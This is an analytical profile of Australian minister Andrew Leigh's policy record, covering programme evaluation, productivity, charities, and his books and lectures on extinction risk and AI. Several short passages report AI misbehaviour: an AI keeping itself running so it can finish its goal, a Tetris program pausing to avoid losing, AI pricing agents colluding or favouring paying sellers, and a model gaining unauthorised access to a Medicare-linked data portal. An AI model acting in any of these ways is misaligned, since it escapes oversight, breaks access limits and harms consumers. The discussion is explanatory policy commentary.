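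Australian governments seldom test their programmes this way. In a June 2024 speech published by the Australian Treasury (2024), Leigh cited research by the think tank CEDA on 20 federal programmes that together cost over $200 billion. CEDA judged that 95% had not been properly evaluated, and estimated that fewer than 1.5% of government evaluations used a randomised design.

The Australian Centre for Evaluation, the government's response, sits inside the Treasury and helps other departments test their programmes, with randomised trials where possible. Public Spectrum's *Will Albanese live up to his own promises to end pork-barrelling?* called it Leigh's "pet project", which seems fair, although its funding was a budget decision that he could not make alone. *Minister's call on evaluation* (Schulz, 2024) gives its small budget as $10 million over four years from 2023, and reports that Leigh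 defended concentrating on a few "flagship" evaluations. Later that year the government offered another $2.1 million in evaluation grants (Schulz, 2024).

The Centre has produced few findings of its own. In an August 2025 speech (Australian Treasury, 2025), Leigh described a trial with the employment department that tests whether offering online jobseekers a voluntary one-on-one coaching session improves their chances of finding work. The Centre does not seem to have published results from that trial or any other. It has set up a searchable library of government evaluations, and the Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Publications* includes a first report on how federal departments evaluate their work.

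The Centre has also reviewed trials that others ran, in Rehill, Slaven and colleagues (2025), *Randomised trials in Australian public policy*. Slaven and Bowers (2025), presenting that review under the same title, counted more than 369 Australian policy trials. About 30% involved behavioural insights, which often means small changes such as rewording a letter or sending a reminder. Those trials are cheap and quick. The jobseeker trial is a better use of the Centre because it tests a service that costs a lot to provide.

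Critics of the method doubt that a good trial settles as much as Leigh suggests. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that a trial can show the average effect on its participants, but by itself provides little evidence about why the effect occurred or whether it would occur elsewhere. Smaller classes raised test scores in a Tennessee trial in the 1980s, but when California cut class sizes statewide a decade later, it had to hire thousands of inexperienced teachers, and any gains were much harder to find.

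Supporters usually answer that governments should run trials in more places and pool the results, and Leigh has praised organisations that do the pooling. This helps show where a programme works, but is less useful for problems like California's, which appear only when a government introduces a programme everywhere at once.

Some people also object to denying a comparison group help that might benefit them. But a lottery is a fair way to choose when there isn't enough money to reach everyone, and Scared Straight showed that the "help" can do harm. A harder limit for Leigh is that governments cannot randomise everything. Parliament could hardly apply a merger law to a random half of the country's companies, so the biggest economic reforms he has worked on rest mostly on kinds of evidence that *Randomistas* ranks below randomised trials.

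### Productivity and "abundance"

Productivity means output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. Leigh says it has grown slowly in Australia for 10 to 15 years. In June 2025, a month after taking responsibility for productivity, he attacked "thickets of regulation" and "cultures of risk aversion" in a speech.

The speech shared its theme with *Abundance* (2025), by the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They argue that progressives in the United States have attached so many rules and procedures to building that they cannot deliver the homes and clean energy they want. Leigh told Walker that the left had ceded "the supply-side agenda to the right" for much of a generation. He wants the left to take it back because cheaper energy and more homes matter most to people on low and middle incomes.

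Chalmers, the treasurer, told the political journalist Michelle Grattan that Leigh had talked him into reading the book. Walker thinks the book led several members of cabinet to talk more about cutting red tape. In August 2025 the government held a three-day roundtable on productivity.

One objection is that many of these rules protect something, such as wildlife or the safety of a building, and that criticising regulation in general is easier than naming the rule to cut. Leigh answers that he is targeting overlapping regulation, which raises the cost of housing and slows renewable energy projects. That aim is easier to defend than general deregulation, but it may also achieve less, since removing a duplicate approval leaves the original in place. Leigh also defends a merger law that has required companies to fill in several hundred new forms. The two positions are compatible if the merger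 rules prevent enough harm to justify the paperwork, and he would presumably apply the same test to every other regulation.

Occupational licensing is his most concrete example. A worker on the Gold Coast in Queensland may need another licence to do the same job in Tweed Heads, just across the border in New South Wales. His interviewer in Brisbane pointed out that the states issue most of these licences. Leigh replied that the federal government was taking the lead on electricians and paying states to make such reforms through national competition policy. But he said electricians often still cannot work across borders. States defend licensing as a guarantee of safety. They could recognise each other's licences without weakening that guarantee if their standards were close enough that nobody gained by qualifying in the laxest state.

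Leigh told the same interviewer that the productivity package in the last budget was "forecast to boost GDP by around $13 billion". He did not say who made the forecast, which measures it includes, or when GDP would reach the higher level.

In 2024 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, modelled reforms to non-competes and similar clauses. It assumed that the reforms would directly raise labour productivity, by an amount that depended on how common non-competes were in each industry, and then calculated the effects on wages, prices and output. According to the parliamentary library, the estimated gain in GDP was between $2.6 billion and $5.1 billion, or 0.10% to 0.19%.

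On the same scale, $13 billion is a little under half a per cent of GDP, which is not absurd for a broad package. But a model of this kind assumes that the reform raises productivity. If the $13 billion comes from a similar model, it is an estimate of what the package would be worth if it worked as intended, not evidence that it will.

Removing a licence or a duplicate approval also tends to produce a one-time rise in output, while growth over decades depends mostly on new products and methods. Leigh wrote about these in *The Shortest History of Innovation* (2026), a book for general readers that follows his *The Shortest History of Economics* (2024).

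### Charities

The main goal in Leigh's charities portfolio is to double philanthropic giving by 2030, which would take growth of about 9% a year if the count starts in 2022, when Labor won office. Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission to examine how to reach it. In 2024 the commission recommended overhauling the rules on which organisations can receive tax-deductible gifts. The government ruled out one of its proposals, ending deductions for gifts to school building funds. One weakness of the goal is that a few very large donations could meet it while the number of people who give keeps falling, the kind of civic decline Leigh described in *Disconnected*.

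### His influence

Grattan told Walker that Leigh was arguably the most influential assistant minister since the role began in the late 1980s, and "the most policy-active of them". That comparison sets a low standard, because by Walker's account assistant ministers mostly give the speeches and handle the small problems that ministers don't want. Gruen, who doubted that academic credentials make a good treasurer, also said Leigh was having influence.

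Michael Brennan, a former chair of the Productivity Commission, was "very confident" that Leigh had a mandate from Chalmers and the other Treasury ministers to pursue his agenda. Brennan knows the department well, but he now runs e61, whose research Leigh relies on for the non-compete ban, so he is not a detached judge. Such a mandate also lasts only as long as the treasurer wants it to. When Walker suggested that Leigh had shaped Labor's second-term agenda, Leigh said that this gave him too much credit. He is probably right about the merger law and the non-compete ban, which needed the treasurer's backing and had support from the ACCC or the unions. The Centre for Evaluation seems less likely to have existed without him.

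## Books and speeches on human extinction and AI

When Leigh entered parliament in 2010, he worried about climate change but not about artificial intelligence. In early 2022 he told the physicist Sean Carroll that AI was the most worrying existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Leigh has set out his views on existential risk mainly in a book he wrote in opposition and a lecture he gave as a minister.

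### *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*

The book (2021) covers four main threats: pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and superintelligence, meaning machines that far outperform people. Leigh begins with the value of future lives. Economists usually discount the future, often by around 5% a year, which he thinks makes sense for money but not for people. Over 500 years, a 5% rate divides the value of a life by about 39 billion, so Leigh points out that Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of everyone alive today combined.

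He then compares prevention to home insurance. A house fire is unlikely, but households pay a little each year because the loss would ruin them. Some of the preventive measures he has in mind cost very little. He told Carroll that the Biological Weapons Convention had a smaller monitoring budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant.

Leigh argues that politicians neglect inexpensive precautions against extinction because voters judge danger by the examples they remember, and human extinction has never happened. Donors also have money at stake in the present. Asteroids are an exception, and governments of all parties have paid to track them. Yet Leigh puts the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike this century at about one in a million, compared with one in 30 for an engineered pandemic.

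Much of the book's second half is about populists, politicians who claim to speak for a pure people against a corrupt elite. Long-term threats call for science, strong institutions, international co-operation and calm, but populists, Leigh writes, are "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international, and anti-irenic", the last word meaning hostile to peace and consensus. He attributes their recent success to insecure work, complacent party elites, racial fear, the speed of change and luck in close elections.

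Leigh also fears that elected populists will become dictators, and he counts lasting authoritarian rule, enforced by surveillance technology, as an existential risk. This argument is weaker than his claim that populists make other risks worse, because a dictatorship in one country can be terrible without ending humanity's prospects, and nationalists are unlikely to found a world government.

Most of his remedies for the individual threats are familiar. Nuclear states should promise not to strike first and take missiles off hair-trigger alert. Firms that print DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences. Programmers should build AI that is observant, humble and altruistic, so that it learns what people want by watching them, and a treaty should eventually enforce such principles. To counter populism, he proposes electoral reforms, aimed mainly at the United States, and a stoic style of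 politics with less outrage.

### The one-in-six estimate

Leigh took his main number from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Australian philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022), the former Labor foreign minister Gareth Evans called Ord's figures "knowledgeable guesstimates" and wanted a clearer account of how they add up. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. Those four total about one in seven. Most of the rest of the one-in-six figure is Ord's allowance for other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones.

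Leigh used the estimate to argue that a typical American is fifteen times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. The arithmetic is sound, since a one-in-six risk spread evenly over a century is about 182 deaths per 100,000 people a year, while American roads kill roughly 12 per 100,000. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What's the worst that could happen?* wrongly applies the same multiple to "the typical Australian". Australia's roads are much safer, so the multiple there would be about forty.

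The comparison is much weaker than its arithmetic. It sets a count of road deaths against Ord's figure of one in six, which is one philosopher's judgement. Ord's estimate also includes collapses and permanent tyrannies that many people would survive, so it isn't a probability of dying. The risk is also unlikely to be even across the century, because the danger from AI depends on systems that did not exist when Leigh wrote. Without Ord's figure for AI, the multiple for Americans drops from fifteen to about six.

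Leigh was more careful in conversation with Carroll, calling Ord's estimates "heavily back of the envelope numbers" that were useful for showing that the risk is nearer one in ten than one in 100,000. That is a fair use of them, and the case for more prevention would hold even if they were several times too high.

### Are the remedies too small?

Reviewers mostly accepted Leigh's account of the dangers but were disappointed by his solutions. Paul ’t Hart, who had worked with Leigh at ANU, complained in *Welcome to the Titanic* (2021) of a "glaring discrepancy between diagnosis and solutions". After chapters on human extinction, Leigh recommends compulsory voting, weekend polling days, independent bodies to draw electoral boundaries and better civics education. ’t Hart compared this to Al Gore following 200 pages on climate catastrophe with advice about light bulbs.

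't Hart's example of a remedy on the right scale is the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror's proposal for a global directorate of trained technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. 't Hart called this deeply controversial, and it looks much like the unaccountable world power that Leigh fears. There is a case for modest remedies if bold ones carry their own existential risk.

Evans made a more damaging point about Australia, the best available test of Leigh's programme because it has had compulsory voting, Saturday elections, ranked ballots and independently drawn electoral boundaries for decades. He allowed that these may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but saw no sign that they had produced far-sighted government, which Leigh also needs.

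The book's reforms are mainly about how people vote, so they also do not address most of the causes of populism. Leigh told Carroll that the loss of good manufacturing jobs had fed populist anger, but moving election day to a weekend would not help a worker whose factory has closed. Even in a healthy democracy, a populist can win a fair election.

### The Giblin Lecture

Leigh returned to the subject at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He had asked in the book why politicians neglect extinction, and in the lecture he asked why markets and governments underinvest in preventing it, focusing on AI and engineered pandemics.

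His answer starts from externalities, the costs or benefits of an action that fall on people who did not choose it. A company that builds a dangerous technology keeps much of the profit and bears only a small part of the risk. Most of those with something to lose have not been born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Countries also have a reason to wait for others to act, because a country that pays for safer laboratories protects everyone. Leigh concludes that economies build dangerous capabilities faster than defences against them.

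He expresses the stakes in a standard welfare equation with one added term:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

W is expected welfare, summed over all future time. The term u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume in year t, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or recession lowers consumption for some years, but extinction sets every later term to zero.

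The lecture puts no numbers into the equation, but Ord's estimate can supply an extinction risk of 0.18% a year. If wellbeing stays constant, that risk removes about 3.5% of total welfare at a discount rate of 5%, and about 65% at a rate of 0.1%. The equation therefore settles little without a judgment about how much the future counts.

Leigh's best reply is that the case doesn't depend on future people. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who used the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $10 million per life, a common American figure, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In Jones's baseline model, people who care nothing for later generations should still spend over 8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. Some versions of the model give 1%, which for Australia would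 be around $28 billion.

These results depend on how much safety the money buys, which nobody knows well. They also change Leigh's diagnosis, because if living people have selfish reasons to spend far more than they do, the main problem cannot be that future generations can't vote. The greater obstacle is getting rival companies and countries to pay for something that protects them all.

Leigh cites a count of 33 biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. He takes the low death toll as evidence that terrorists lacked the ability rather than the will to kill more, and argues that AI and cheap DNA synthesis are removing that limit. Researchers have already assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about US$100,000.

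Leigh's evidence on AI includes a survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), he shortened this to a 5% chance that superintelligence "ends the world", and said he wouldn't board a plane with those odds of crashing. The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

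Leigh also worries about AI that does exactly what its owner wants. A government or company with AI far more intelligent than humans could gain such an advantage that elections, market competition and diplomacy no longer restrain it. He presents this as an extreme form of monopoly. This concern is a useful addition to the usual warnings about AI escaping human control, because solving that technical problem would make the danger of monopoly worse if the wrong people controlled the AI.

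Leigh links both dangers to recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of AI helps to design the next. A leader in that process could pull ahead before outsiders had time to check what it was doing. He therefore suggests slowing the process at the most advanced companies, or scrutinising it more closely, even if that means less progress. He also favours "wise AI", designed to recognise its own uncertainty and weigh other perspectives.

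Leigh does not say what level of automation would trigger a limit or who would enforce it. Australia could do little alone because, as he said in the Brisbane interview, the most advanced models are largely American and Chinese. A limit on only some companies might also let a less careful rival take the lead. Leigh acknowledges in the lecture that these risks need international co-operation, but his five closing priorities include no treaty text, budget or deadline. He also does not discuss a tax or strict liability, the remedies economists usually propose for an externality.

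In *Weakness of economics of extinction*, the Canberra columnist Crispin Hull doubted that economics could handle human extinction. He argued that because the cost of extinction is in theory infinite, the price worth paying to avoid it is also infinite, which no government will contemplate. He concluded that "morality and economics do not mix" and wanted an economics of extinction that would restrain billionaires' pursuit of wealth and power.

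Jones's method answers the first objection, because people put a finite price on risks to their own lives. The objection has more force against Leigh's other argument, that future lives count as much as present ones. If trillions of future lives count equally, almost any sacrifice now looks justified, and cost-benefit analysis is no longer a usable guide. Hull's complaint about concentrated wealth is closer to Leigh's lecture than Hull suggests. Leigh also warns about concentrated power, but he says much less about how to break it up.

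### Other statements on AI

Leigh's basic position on superintelligence has changed little since 2022, when he told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that "we need to build the guardrails before the highway". He used the same image on Hobart radio four years later. He also said then that nobody should assume a superintelligence would share humanity's goals, and that simple instructions such as maximising happiness could go badly wrong.

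Carroll pressed Leigh on a weak point, arguing that people want to survive because evolution made them that way, but an AI could be brilliant and not care whether anyone switched it off. Leigh replied that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, since it cannot finish the job once it is off. He mentioned a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost. The example shows a program exploiting its instructions, which is a real problem, but it does not show a program resisting its owners.

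In a 2023 speech at the McKell Institute, a Sydney think tank, Leigh named five things that could leave a few companies in control of AI: expensive chips, private data, the advantage of having more users, scarce staff, and firms that welcome outside developers and later shut them out. His book *The Shortest History of Economics* (2024) combined both concerns with optimism about work. According to Capital Brief's *AI poses a 'catastrophic risk' but could also make us wealthier*, he called himself a "congenital optimist" and thought it too early to prepare for a world without jobs.

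His most academic treatment is the Ted Evans Lecture of March 2026, the Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026). Leigh argues that AI weakens the signals economists rely on. A good essay used to show that a student had learned something, and a purchase used to show what a customer wanted, but now a chatbot may have written the essay or influenced what the customer wants. He examines eight areas of economics and finds that information and routine thinking become cheap while judgement and responsibility stay scarce. In a newspaper version, Leigh (2026) advised professionals to prioritise discernment over routine expertise.

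The advice makes sense if AI remains an assistant. Two months later, in Tasmania, Leigh discussed machines that might surpass people at everything, presumably including judgement. The two lectures may describe different stages of the same technology, but he hasn't said how long he expects the first stage to last.

The Australian Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (June 2026) is the speech closest to his own portfolio. It concerns AI agents that shop or set prices on someone's behalf. An agent might favour sellers that pay it, or detect that a customer's fridge has just broken and charge more. Sellers' agents might also learn to keep prices high without any human agreeing to a cartel, as language models have done in simulated markets.

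Leigh proposes that an AI agent's owner disclose commissions, keep records and answer for what the agent does. He also wants regulators to use many test agents as mystery shoppers, varying a fictional buyer's income or urgency to see whether the price changes. This is far more workable than a limit on AI self-improvement, because Australia can police sales to Australians wherever the model was built.

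In October 2026, *What Should AI Love?* (Leigh, 2026) considered how AI affects human relationships. Leigh cited a survey in which 23% of Australians in Generation Z said they would sometimes rather stay home with a chatbot than go out with friends. In keeping with *Disconnected*, he proposed strengthening clubs and neighbourhood groups. He also cited a study in which 105 cancer patients preferred AI-written expressions of empathy to doctors' versions 72% of the time. He overstated this result by taking it to mean that the AI's words gave more comfort, since the patients were comparing written statements, not receiving care.

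In the same speech, Leigh forecast that, at the current pace, AI systems in 2030 will be "one hundred times as capable" as today's. He cited a measure that has doubled roughly every seven months. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, or 46 months. Counting from October 2026, that ends in August 2030, so the date is right if the trend holds. But the measure tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, judged by how long they take a person. An agent that can do a 100-hour job instead of a one-hour job has improved enormously, but that does not make it 100 times as capable in general.

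### Which of these views are policy

Leigh does not hold the AI portfolio, which belongs to Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, who commented on a draft of the Giblin Lecture. In July 2026 Albanese set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to work with them (Albanese 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*). He gave Chalmers responsibility for AI's part in the productivity agenda, which is the part of AI policy that overlaps with Leigh's job.

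For most of this period the government was less cautious about AI than Leigh was in his lectures. It had planned mandatory guardrails for AI, then decided to rely on existing laws. According to de Silva, in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, Leigh was one of the senior Labor figures who had argued for this lighter regulation. He could consistently want few rules for a shop's chatbot and strict ones for the most powerful models. But existing consumer law would not restrain a superintelligence, and the approach he supported did not fill that gap.

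The government began to close this gap on 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese promised a regulator and legally binding standards for companies building the most advanced models. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. Leigh had listed evaluation and monitoring among the defences he wanted. The announced measures do not include his limits on recursive self-improvement, his "wise AI" or the mystery-shopping agents, which remain his own suggestions.

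The government shares Leigh's position on data centres. He said on television on 5 December that operators must bring their own power, use little water and benefit the local community. He also encourages employers to use AI to improve jobs rather than replace them, but this is only advice.

The November announcement followed a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That sequence fits Leigh's argument that governments respond more readily to visible crises than to warnings.
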